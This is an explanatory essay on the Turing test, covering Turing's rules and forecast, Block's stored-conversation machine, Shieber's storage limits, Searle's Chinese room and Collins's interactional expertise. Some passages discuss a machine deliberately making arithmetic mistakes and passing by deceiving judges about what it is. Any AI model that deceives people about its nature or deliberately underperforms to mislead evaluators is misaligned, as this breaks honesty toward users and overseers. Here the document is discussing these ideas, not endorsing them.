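# The Turing Test as a Test of Linguistic and Practical Expertise

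## Turing's imitation game and the question it replaced

The Turing test is a test of machines by written conversation. A judge types questions to two hidden players, a human and a machine pretending to be human, and must then say which is which. The British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He called the underlying game the imitation game. It can be played without a machine, since any pretender (the imitator) can try to pass for any genuine player (the target). Sociologists have since played it with people to find out whether someone can master the talk of a practice without being able to carry it out. Both uses raise the question of what judges learn about a player's understanding or abilities when they cannot tell that player from a genuine one by talk alone.

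Turing started with the question "Can machines think?" and gave it up within a paragraph. Answering it would have required defining "machine" and "think", and if ordinary usage fixed the definitions, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". His replacement question was how well a machine would do in a game. He accepted that people would disagree about whether this was a fair replacement, and he spent almost half of the paper on objections.

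### The rules of 1950

Turing's first version of the game is played by three people, with no machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and then declares which is the man and which is the woman. The players write their answers so that their voices don't give them away, ideally using a teleprinter (an electric typewriter that sends text down a wire). The man is the imitator, and he wins if the judge gets it wrong. In Turing's example, the judge asks X about the length of his or her hair, and the man answers that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman is the target and tries to help the judge. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can also protest that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help her, because the man can type the same thing.

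Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. His criterion compares these two error rates.

Turing allowed only digital computers to play, but he included ones that had not yet been built. To the suggestion that someone should gather some judges, try the computers of 1950 and compile statistics, he replied that he was asking whether "imaginable computers" would do well. He could narrow the question to a single computer, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, provided it has the right programme. The open question is whether a suitable programme is possible, and a bad performance by one particular machine does not answer it.

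The judge may ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the judge first asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The judge then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the player answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but elsewhere in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine. Finally, the judge poses a chess problem, and after 15 seconds the player finds the move that gives checkmate.

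### A woman or a human being

This does not make clear whom the machine has to imitate. If it takes over the man's part, it should pretend to be a woman, and some commentators, including Sterrett and Traiger, have read the paper that way. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely on balance. He points to a later passage in which Turing gives the part of the target to "a man". He also cites Turing's radio talks, in which the machine has to imitate a brain (1951) and pretend to be a man (1952).

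The choice affects what the game compares. If the machine must pass for a woman, it and the man have the same task, and neither can succeed simply by being itself. If it must pass for a human being, its task differs from the man's, and one may wonder why Turing included the man and the woman. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called their game a red herring. Copeland answers that the game is part of the scoring, because the machine has to match the judge's error rate in it. That seems right, because without the game between the man and the woman, "as often" has nothing to refer to.

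Hardly anyone has measured that rate. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, measured it at a New Zealand university before testing a language model. Of their 37 judges, 16 (43%) identified the man correctly, which is not statistically different from guessing. At least for players like theirs, then, Turing's criterion is close to the simpler requirement that judges do no better than chance.

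Turing changed the rules in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. A jury replaces the single judge. Its members, who must not be experts on machines, question one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of them, though Turing did not say how large that proportion must be. The jury may say anything, including "I put it to you that you are only pretending to be a man", and the machine may use tricks such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes. This version drops the man-woman game and therefore the baseline it provided.

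A judge who questions only one player at a time has nobody to compare it with. Turing worried that a wary jury would then answer "machine" every time, so he put real men among the players. Judges may also have the opposite bias, since people readily see a mind in whatever talks to them. Temtsin and colleagues prefer the three-player game partly because the judge must call one player human and the other a machine, and so cannot call both human.

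### Why the players type

Besides hiding voices, the teleprinter keeps physical differences from affecting the verdict. Turing valued his form of the question because it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, even if a chemist learned to make skin. He also didn't want to mark a machine down for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. On the radio he made the same point about the brain's "consistency of cold porridge", which a machine wouldn't need in order to think.

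The same rule excludes demonstrations of practical skill, which is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than looks. Players may boast of their charms, strength or heroism as much as they like, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing also thought the question-and-answer method suitable for "introducing" almost any field of human endeavour, but a field can be introduced without testing whether the player can perform in it. Two of his sample questions do test performance, because a person who types the right sum has added and a person who types the mating move has played chess. Swimming, surgery and carpentry can't be performed by typing, so the judge gets only what the player says about them. A player who answers well about dovetail joints may be a carpenter, may have spent years in the company of carpenters, or may have read a great deal.

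This was no loss for Turing's purpose, since he wanted to know about thinking and counted manual skill as physical rather than intellectual. It is less clear that he drew the line between the two in the right place, and one remark suggests that he was not entirely sure talk could be separated from bodily experience. He guessed that a machine would need 10^9 binary digits of storage to play well, "at any rate against a blind man". He believed that most of the brain's storage probably holds visual impressions, so it seems a machine might need much more memory to match what a sighted person could say.

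### The criterion and the forecast

Turing's best-known numbers come from a forecast, not from either set of rules. He predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play well enough that the average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. This forecast uses a different threshold from the criterion and adds a time limit.

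A machine could fulfil Turing's prediction and still fall far short of the standard. A judge who is right in 70% of games mistakes the machine for the human in the other 30%, so the prediction requires a win rate of only 30%. A machine that judges could not tell from its target would win 50% of games. In the New Zealand baseline, 21 of 37 judges were wrong, so a machine would need to win about 57% to match it. Temtsin and colleagues object to later tests that treated the five minutes as a rule. Their own judges, who could stop when they liked, spent an average of 24 minutes on the man and the woman.

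When Newman suggested in a radio discussion that a machine would need a long time before it stood any chance "with no questions barred", Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, cites this answer against the common belief that he expected a machine to pass by about 2000. The two dates are consistent, because he expected a respectable showing in short games by the end of the century, but nothing much closer to real success until at least the middle of the next.

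It is less clear how seriously Turing meant the game as an experiment. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered the paper as "propaganda", written quickly and with enjoyment to make philosophers, mathematicians and scientists take computers seriously. A conference paper of July 2026, *Alan Turing's Rhetoric of "Experiment" and the Status of the Turing Test*, similarly argues that his talk of experiment was a move in a public controversy and misled some later readers. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". He may well have meant the game as both propaganda and an experiment. He did not fix the number of judges or the length of a game, so whoever runs the test has to choose these and define a pass.

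### The sonnet and the parrot

Turing answered one objection at greatest length in conversation, and it came from Jefferson, who later appeared with him on the radio. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and also know that it had written it.

Turing replied that if Jefferson meant this strictly, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and by the same reasoning nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. In practice, people follow what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then pointed out that examiners already use an oral examination, or viva voce, to tell whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This is the imitation game without the player who is being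 imitated.

In Turing's imagined viva, an examiner questions the machine about a sonnet it has written, which opens, like Shakespeare's, by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan. The machine agrees but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the machine to agree that Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds one of Christmas in a way, and remarks that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine doubts that the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one.

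Each question in the exchange takes up the last answer and moves it somewhere the player could not easily have prepared for, from metre to flattery to a character in a novel to what a phrase ordinarily means. A machine that merely played a recording of someone reading a sonnet, which is the sort of device Turing thought Jefferson had in mind, would fail at the second question. The dialogue is not evidence about machines, since Turing wrote both parts, but it shows how demanding a conversation he imagined when he spoke of playing well. A tester who lets judges chat about the weather for five minutes has set an easier test. Whether even answers this good would prove understanding is a separate dispute.

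### What a failure shows

Turing granted that his game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a computer would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Likewise, a machine might lose because it does something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well.

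So Turing meant success to count in a machine's favour, but not failure to count for much against it. A machine may lose because it has no thoughts, but also because it lies badly or does arithmetic too well. Copeland uses this concession to correct writers, including Hodges and the philosopher Ned Block, who have said that Turing defined thinking as success in the game. A definition would have to cover every case of thinking, and Turing had just described a thinking machine that might fail. Copeland compares breathing: a person who breathes unaided is alive, but someone on a ventilator may be alive too. On the radio Turing told his colleagues, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and proposed instead to call machines that pass "Grade A" machines.

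The last part of the 1950 paper is about how to build a machine that could play the game. Turing doubted that programmers could write out an adult mind line by line, and suggested starting with a simple programme, like a child's mind, and educating it. He did not think it mattered much if the pupil lacked legs and perhaps eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as proof that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Yet a few pages later he suggested two ways to begin, either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. A machine taught the second way would take the same typed test as any other, though it would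 have learned English by looking at things. Turing did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both.

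## Whether passing shows intelligence

Turing meant success in the game to count in a machine's favour, but people disagree about what it shows. The most modest conclusion is that a machine that passes behaves intelligently, because its answers are as apt as a person's. A bolder conclusion is that it understands the questions and its own answers. Some people go further and conclude that it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. Understanding and consciousness need not go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language, and some philosophers think a program could produce understanding without consciousness.

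People also disagree about how firmly a pass supports any of these conclusions. The strongest view defines intelligence as the ability to pass, which conflicts with Turing's concession that a thinking machine might fail. A weaker view is that a pass proves intelligence, because nothing unintelligent could pass, though some intelligent things may fail. The weakest view is that a pass is evidence of intelligence, which later discoveries could outweigh. One imaginable exception is enough to refute the definition or a claim of strict logical proof, but a pass can still be evidence if exceptions are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, probably few people have ever defended the definition, although many objections to the test only make sense against it.

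### From a pass to intelligence in two steps

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, sets out the argument with two premises:

1. If a player passes a Turing test, it gives sensible replies to what the judge types.
2. If a player gives sensible replies to what the judge types, it is intelligent.

A player that passes is therefore intelligent. "Sensible" here means roughly that the replies could have come from a person, since that is what the judge is checking for.

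Premise 1 depends on the judges. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) illustrates this with ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words and ranks them. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the word "father" outranks "everybody", and the program asks what else comes to mind about the person's father. When it finds no key word, it returns to an earlier remark or uses a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block thought it silly to make whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are. He also worried that a judge might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style.

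Better testing can fix much of this. A judge in Turing's game knows that one of the players is a machine and tries to identify it, which ELIZA's users were not doing. Testers can also use more skilled judges and run more and longer games. Block granted Premise 1 for the sake of argument, supposing that someone could define "sensible" without relying on judges, and attacked Premise 2.

*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, criticizes Turing for not arguing for Premise 2 at any length. His defenders often say that people judge one another by their answers, so it is only fair to judge machines the same way. The essay replies that people assume any human being they see can think, and use conversation only to find out how well. This is a fair point against Turing's comparison with an oral examination. The examiner already knows that the student has a mind and is testing only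 whether the student has understood the subject. A judge questioning an unknown machine has no such knowledge to start from. But that doesn't make the machine's answers worthless as evidence, and a judge who cannot see the players has little else to go on.

Shieber compares two ways of thinking about intelligence. It might be like a bad cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can fake one by coughing and staying in bed. Or it might be like fluency in Italian. If someone has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say he is only faking his fluency to win a scholarship. People who find Premise 2 obvious think of intelligence as like fluency, while those who reject it think good answers are symptoms of a hidden cause.

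### A pass as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) by asking how much a player needs to pass under unrestricted questioning. He compared it with a quick test for whether a city is great. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them on any day almost certainly offers much more, unless its officials hired an orchestra and rented a painting just to pass.

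Dennett thought that conversation works in the same way, because understanding even a simple sentence can require knowledge of almost anything. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", or because "they feared violence". A reader can't tell from grammar alone who "they" are in either sentence, and has to know something about what committees worry about and what demonstrators sometimes want. Since the judge can move to any subject, a player with a narrow stock of knowledge should soon struggle. Dennett concluded, in words that Shieber quotes, that the test was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

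Dennett's argument supports only a test in which judges can raise any subject. It also works best when nobody has prepared for the test. A city could pass a test of greatness by renting a Rembrandt for the inspector's visit, without being great, and people who enter programs in Turing test competitions have usually built them to pass.

The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that a pass is "a source of good inductive evidence". Shieber explains that this can mean two things. A judge may infer from a sample of good answers that the machine has a general ability to give them, or may conclude that intelligence explains the answers better than anything else does. The philosopher Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that the particular program the machine was following explained the answers better. Moor replied that intelligence explained them at least as well.

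Both explanations can be true. We can explain a person's answers in terms of nerve cells, and this doesn't count against the explanation that the person understood the question. Stalker's objection works only if something about the program rules out intelligence. In that case a judge should revise the verdict, as Moor allowed. He wrote that "reassessment is called for" if someone discovers that a human had been operating the machine by remote control.

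How strongly a pass supports a claim of intelligence depends on how the test is run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the length of the questioning, the skill of the judges and of the human players, and the number of separate games as factors. A machine that fools one inexperienced judge for a few minutes may have been lucky. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for success over many long games against experts, but something other than intelligence could still explain it.

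### Block's stored conversations

Block described a machine that would pass the test every time but, he thought, would obviously have no intelligence. The information theorist Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, and Block worked it out in detail.

The number of sequences of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In Block's thought experiment, a very large team of programmers goes through these sequences and keeps the ones that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They then store these conversations in a machine.

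When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and it continues this way for an hour. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

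Such a machine can reply sensibly to anything, so by Premise 2 it is intelligent. Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any cleverness it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of the pun and stored it for that exact conversation.

Block did not think that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers, even though people design all machines. If programmers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own although its parents helped to produce it. He also did not require a machine to work as people do. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked differently. He claimed only that at least one way of producing good answers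 does not count as intelligence.

Ordinary judgements about people seem to follow the same rule. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Anyone who discovers this stops admiring his chess, although his moves are as good as before.

### How large the table would be

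The table grows quickly as the conversation gets longer. Suppose each message has 100 characters and the keyboard has 30 symbols. There are then 30^100 possible messages, or about 10^148, and the table needs a row for each of them just to answer the judge's opening message. The reply to the second message also depends on the first, so the table needs a row for every pair of messages, or about 10^295 rows.

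In a rough estimate, Block supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test takes about 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations. The tree needs branches only for the judge's half of the conversation, but that still leaves about 10^750 paths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's figure of about 10^22278 for 50 exchanges.

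Shieber compared such numbers with how much information the universe can store. If every bit took up the smallest volume that could hold one, about 10^-35 metres across, the part of the universe that can affect a given place would hold at most about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. Work on quantum gravity gives a much lower limit of about 10^120 bits, because it bases the limit on a region's surface area rather than its volume. The table for a single 100-character message would fit within the cruder limit but not the stricter one, and the table for two messages would exceed both.

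Most of those messages are gibberish, and a machine could give them all the same puzzled reply. Shieber's calculation allows for this by using the information content of real English, about one bit per character, which gives about 2^100, or 10^30, likely messages of 100 characters. Every further message multiplies the table by 10^30, so it reaches the stricter limit at the judge's fourth message and exceeds even 10^200 at the seventh. Shieber puts the critical length at about 670 characters or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Typing is slower, so a typed test might need a few minutes. Even if he had underestimated the storage by a factor of 10^1000, the critical length would rise only to about 800 words.

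Shieber later took the speed of light into account in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). A larger store holds more replies, but the machine can't use a reply that arrives from a distant part of the store after the test is over. Shieber calculated that such a machine could pass a spoken test of at most about 27 seconds, or 18 seconds with the stricter limit on storage. A store one mile in radius that held a terabit per cubic centimetre would hold enough replies for less than six seconds of the test.

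These limits apply to a machine that is ready for every conversation. A machine with far fewer stored replies might still pass if the judge happened to ask the right questions. Shieber accounts for this luck by treating the test as a sample, like darts thrown at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, at least half of the board is probably red. Similarly, if a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it will do well in more than 75% of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than e^(-*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

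This is why Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner checks a claim by repeated challenges until the chance of error is negligible. The comparison depends on how the questions are chosen. Real judges don't choose conversations at random, and if they all ask about the same few subjects, they learn only about those. Shieber himself warns against the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program's builders have prepared. Someone who reads the transcript can't tell such a demo from a real test.

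### What Block's objection still refutes

Shieber grants that Block is right in principle. Block had anticipated the problem of size and replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible. If "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine that replied sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Since people can describe such a machine without contradiction, the definition is wrong, and so is any claim that passing the test logically guarantees intelligence.

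Turing may not have needed either claim. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that it was enough for Turing if, in the actual world, machines that do well in the game think. A machine too large to exist in the universe is not an exception to that.

Block also replied that anyone who excludes the lookup table because it needs too much storage has set a condition on what happens inside the machine, and has therefore accepted that good answers alone are not enough. This seems right. Shieber responds that, given modest assumptions about physics, the test can show whether a player meets the condition, so a judge can tell that the machine isn't looking up every answer without having to open it.

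A machine that passes without using a complete table of stored conversations could still be doing something that falls short of intelligence. Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but has not proved that whatever passes is intelligent. Block suggested a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks. It would not have to be perfect, since real people misread questions, lose interest and complain about the test. Calculating the size of a complete table cannot rule out such a hybrid, so judges have to rule it out through skilled and varied questioning.

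A few critics have doubted that the table is as stupid as Block thought. McDermott imagines that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out results in advance and storing them. If they automated this and kept going, they might end up with a giant table of replies that nobody had invented. Someone who credited the original program with thoughts would then have to explain when it lost them. This table differs slightly from Block's, in which people wrote every line, and the example only matters to someone who accepts that a program could have a mind. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is correct, the table gives no reason to examine those processes.

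The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) also proposes a practical remedy, which is to limit the machine's memory to within about a factor of ten of human memory. This excludes the table without requiring an estimate of what the universe can hold, but testers must know something about the machine besides its answers.

### Why a language model is not the table

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not store a reply for every conversation, as Block's machine does. They can look like his machine because they take in huge amounts of human writing and then produce fluent replies. In training, a model adjusts a large set of numbers, its parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the text. When someone types a message, the model uses those numbers to calculate which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them and repeats the calculation.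 It can do this for a message that nobody has typed before.

A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, while Block's table would need around 10^120 rows for the judge's first four messages alone. The model would probably also satisfy Pruss's limit, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an estimate by the physicist Frank Tipler that the brain can hold up to 10^15 bits. Models memorise some passages from their training text, but they don't have nearly enough room to store a memorised answer to everything.

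In principle, someone could write out everything a model would do as a table. With 100,000 different tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the table would have 10^5000 rows. But Block thought that one could also write such a table for a human being's responses. His point was that two systems can give the same answers by different processes, so the existence of an equivalent table does not make either the model or the person unintelligent.

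It doesn't make the model intelligent either. Block said his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He admitted that he could not say much about what this richness was, but suggested that it might involve general principles of learning and problem solving. Whether a particular model has such principles depends on how it works.

His worry about borrowed intelligence still applies in a weaker form, because although no programmer wrote the model's replies, people wrote the text from which it learned. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2025) suggests that recorded language contains many features of intelligence, which a program may be able to reproduce without thinking as people do. This possibility also weakens Dennett's comparison with the great city, because the city's orchestra is a by-product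 of its greatness, whereas a language model is trained directly to continue text as people would.

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they combine pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Rapaport replies that one could describe a brain just as dismissively, as a system for firing neurons, although almost everyone agrees that the firings somehow produce meaning. The comparison shows that describing a system's lowest-level process isn't enough to settle whether it understands anything, but it doesn't establish that language models do.

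### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) offered an argument that would settle whether passing the test shows intelligence for every program, however compact or complicated. He was responding to claims that a program by Roger Schank, which answered questions about simple stories, understood them.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and later a third, with rules for which symbols to pass back out. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call his symbols answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since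 he is running one by following the rules.

Many researchers answered Searle with the systems reply. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, this reply holds that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that a person working by hand might need 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Any understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, not in the worker's head.

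Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that this doesn't show that the system understands nothing. The man reports what he himself understands, and he may be unable to report on a process he carries out step by step. Searle thought it absurd to suppose that there was a second understanding in him. He said the only reason to suppose so was that the system could pass the Turing test, and whether passing is enough to show understanding was the question at issue. He was right that his opponents couldn't simply appeal to the test. But his own answer assumes, as they do not, that nothing in the man understands unless the man does.

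According to the robot reply, a program in a room might not understand, but putting it in a robot with a camera and limbs would give its symbols some connection with the things they stand for. Searle remarked that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also argued that the robot would make no difference. If the man sat inside it, some of his incoming symbols would come from the camera and some of his outgoing ones would move the legs, but he would not know this and would understand no more than before. Searle again infers from the man's ignorance that there is no understanding anywhere, so his answer to the robot reply is only as good as his answer to the systems reply.

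Searle attacks the conclusion about understanding, one of the three that people draw from a pass. He does not deny that the room behaves intelligently, since he stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. Consciousness is not his direct target either. He connected it with understanding, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject that connection can treat the two separately.

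If Searle's argument works, it damages the test more than Block's does. Good conversation would never be evidence that a machine that only runs a program understands, because the judge would know in advance that it cannot. Appealing to limits on storage does not answer the argument, since the rules in the room can be as short as one likes. Shieber does not try to refute Searle, and calls the argument's basis "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against". That is too dismissive, because Searle gives reasons, though they are not strong enough to settle the matter.

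### Whether the test rewards deception

In *Intelligence is not deception*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025) raises a different objection. He accepts judging intelligence by behaviour, but argues that the test measures the wrong behaviour, because a machine passes by deceiving the judge about what it is and there is no obvious reason to connect intelligence with deceiving people.

Because the test focuses on deception, a machine can pass because its builders were good at tricks. An intelligent machine that refused to lie would fail as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. Pantsar accepts that Turing probably didn't regard deception as the mark of intelligence, and thinks he chose impersonation because it suited an experiment. He prefers Sterrett's reading of the game, in which the man also has to pretend.

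Pantsar's alternative is a community-based intelligence test. Testers introduce an AI system into an existing group of people who regularly interact on some platform, without telling them about the test. The system passes if the members haven't identified it as a computer after enough interactions. Ideally, its developers should not have built it to pass. Pantsar thinks there are many kinds of intelligence, and that experts in a field are the best judges of intelligence in that field. A group of mathematicians, for example, could judge whether a newcomer contributed intelligently to their work.

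This design has advantages over a short interrogation. The community's members see how the system responds to problems that matter to them, over a longer period, and nobody has to invent trick questions. But people who don't suspect a machine may never ask the questions that would expose one, which was Block's worry about ELIZA. The design also still involves some deception. The testers hide the truth from the community, and the system fails if the members find out that it is a computer, even if they all think it is brilliant. A community could instead know what the system was and judge only its contributions, which would avoid the deception but would no longer be an imitation game.

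### Being intelligent and being taken for intelligent

Rapaport describes the current dispute about language models as three claims that can't all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and these models are stochastic parrots that do not think. Block and Searle would reject the claim that passing guarantees thought. Others deny that the models have passed, though whether they have depends on the rules and results of particular tests. A third group accepts that the models think.

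Rapaport points to a weaker version of the first claim, that if a machine passes, the judge will take it to be intelligent. This is much easier to defend because it doesn't require the judge to be right. He also thinks it matters more in practice. Many ordinary users already treat language models as intelligent, while many experts notice abilities missing from the same output. Turing had predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport considers that change in how people talk and act more important than what intelligence "really is".

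This may describe how people behave, but it leaves open whether they are making a mistake. For some purposes, though, knowing the answer would not help them much. Rapaport worries that users take what a model writes at face value, and a fluent answer can be false whether or not its source is intelligent. In an example he borrows about prediction, "pigs fly" may well be more common in print than "pigs walk", although only the second is true.

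## Talking about a practice and being able to do it

A judge may want to know whether a player who talks like a carpenter can also do carpentry, which is a narrower question than whether the player is intelligent. Since the judge has only the player's talk as evidence, the answer depends on how talking about a practice relates to being able to do it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing a fact from knowing how to do something. Knowing that Turin is in Italy is the first kind of knowledge, and knowing how to swim or make a pie is the second. In the address and later in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the view that knowing how to do something is just knowing facts about it, which he called the "intellectualist legend".

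The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes several of Gilbert Ryle's arguments. The most famous is a regress. Suppose that people could act intelligently only by first considering the right facts. People can also consider facts well or badly, so to do that intelligently they would first have to consider other facts, and so on, and they could never begin. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he summed this up by saying that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. He also thought that nobody could make a stupid chess player clever just by telling him truths. Finally, knowing how comes in degrees. Someone can partly know how to swim, but nobody partly knows that Turin is in Italy.

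Carl Ginet answered Ryle's regress argument in 1975 by pointing out that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without thinking about it, although she is using her knowledge that the door opens that way. If people can use facts without first considering them, the regress never starts. Since 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle attacked, its defenders have argued that to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. One problem for this view is that an instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a learner that she could swim that way too, and the learner can believe this and still be unable to swim. Defenders usually reply that the learner knows the fact but does not grasp it in the practical way that swimmers do. Critics object that this practical grasp is obscure, or is just knowing how under another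 name.

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to swim is knowledge of a fact. The judge in an imitation game doesn't need to settle this, because both sides accept that someone can state the facts about swimming and still be unable to swim. Even if knowing how to swim is knowledge of a fact, nobody can show by typing that they know it in the way swimmers do.

### Fluency without the skill

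On Ryle's distinction, someone who talks well about swimming but cannot swim seems to know only some facts. The sociologist Harry Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argued that another kind of knowledge lies between facts and bodily skill. A person who spends long enough among practitioners can learn to talk expertly about what they do without learning to do it.

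Collins had done this himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years in close contact with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from violent events such as collisions between black holes. By the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them, though he had never built apparatus, done calculations or helped write a paper in the field.

He and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. It is mastery of a practice language, the way people talk within an activity such as tennis or gravitational wave physics. Contributory expertise is the ability to carry out the activity and add to it, which is what people usually mean by expertise.

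In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) stress that speaking a practice language is itself a skill. It involves far more than words and grammar, and people acquire it by taking part in conversations, often without being able to say what they have learned. In Ryle's terms, an interactional expert does know how to do something, namely talk as practitioners do.

Practitioners, too, can normally understand and discuss practical work they cannot do, because they need this ability to work together. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions, for example, has to coordinate with colleagues whose jobs he or she cannot do. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that a new recruit learns only one or two of the field's many practical jobs. An outsider who learns none of them is therefore not much worse at understanding the rest. Collins thinks that managers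 of large projects and scientists who review other people's papers rely on the same ability.

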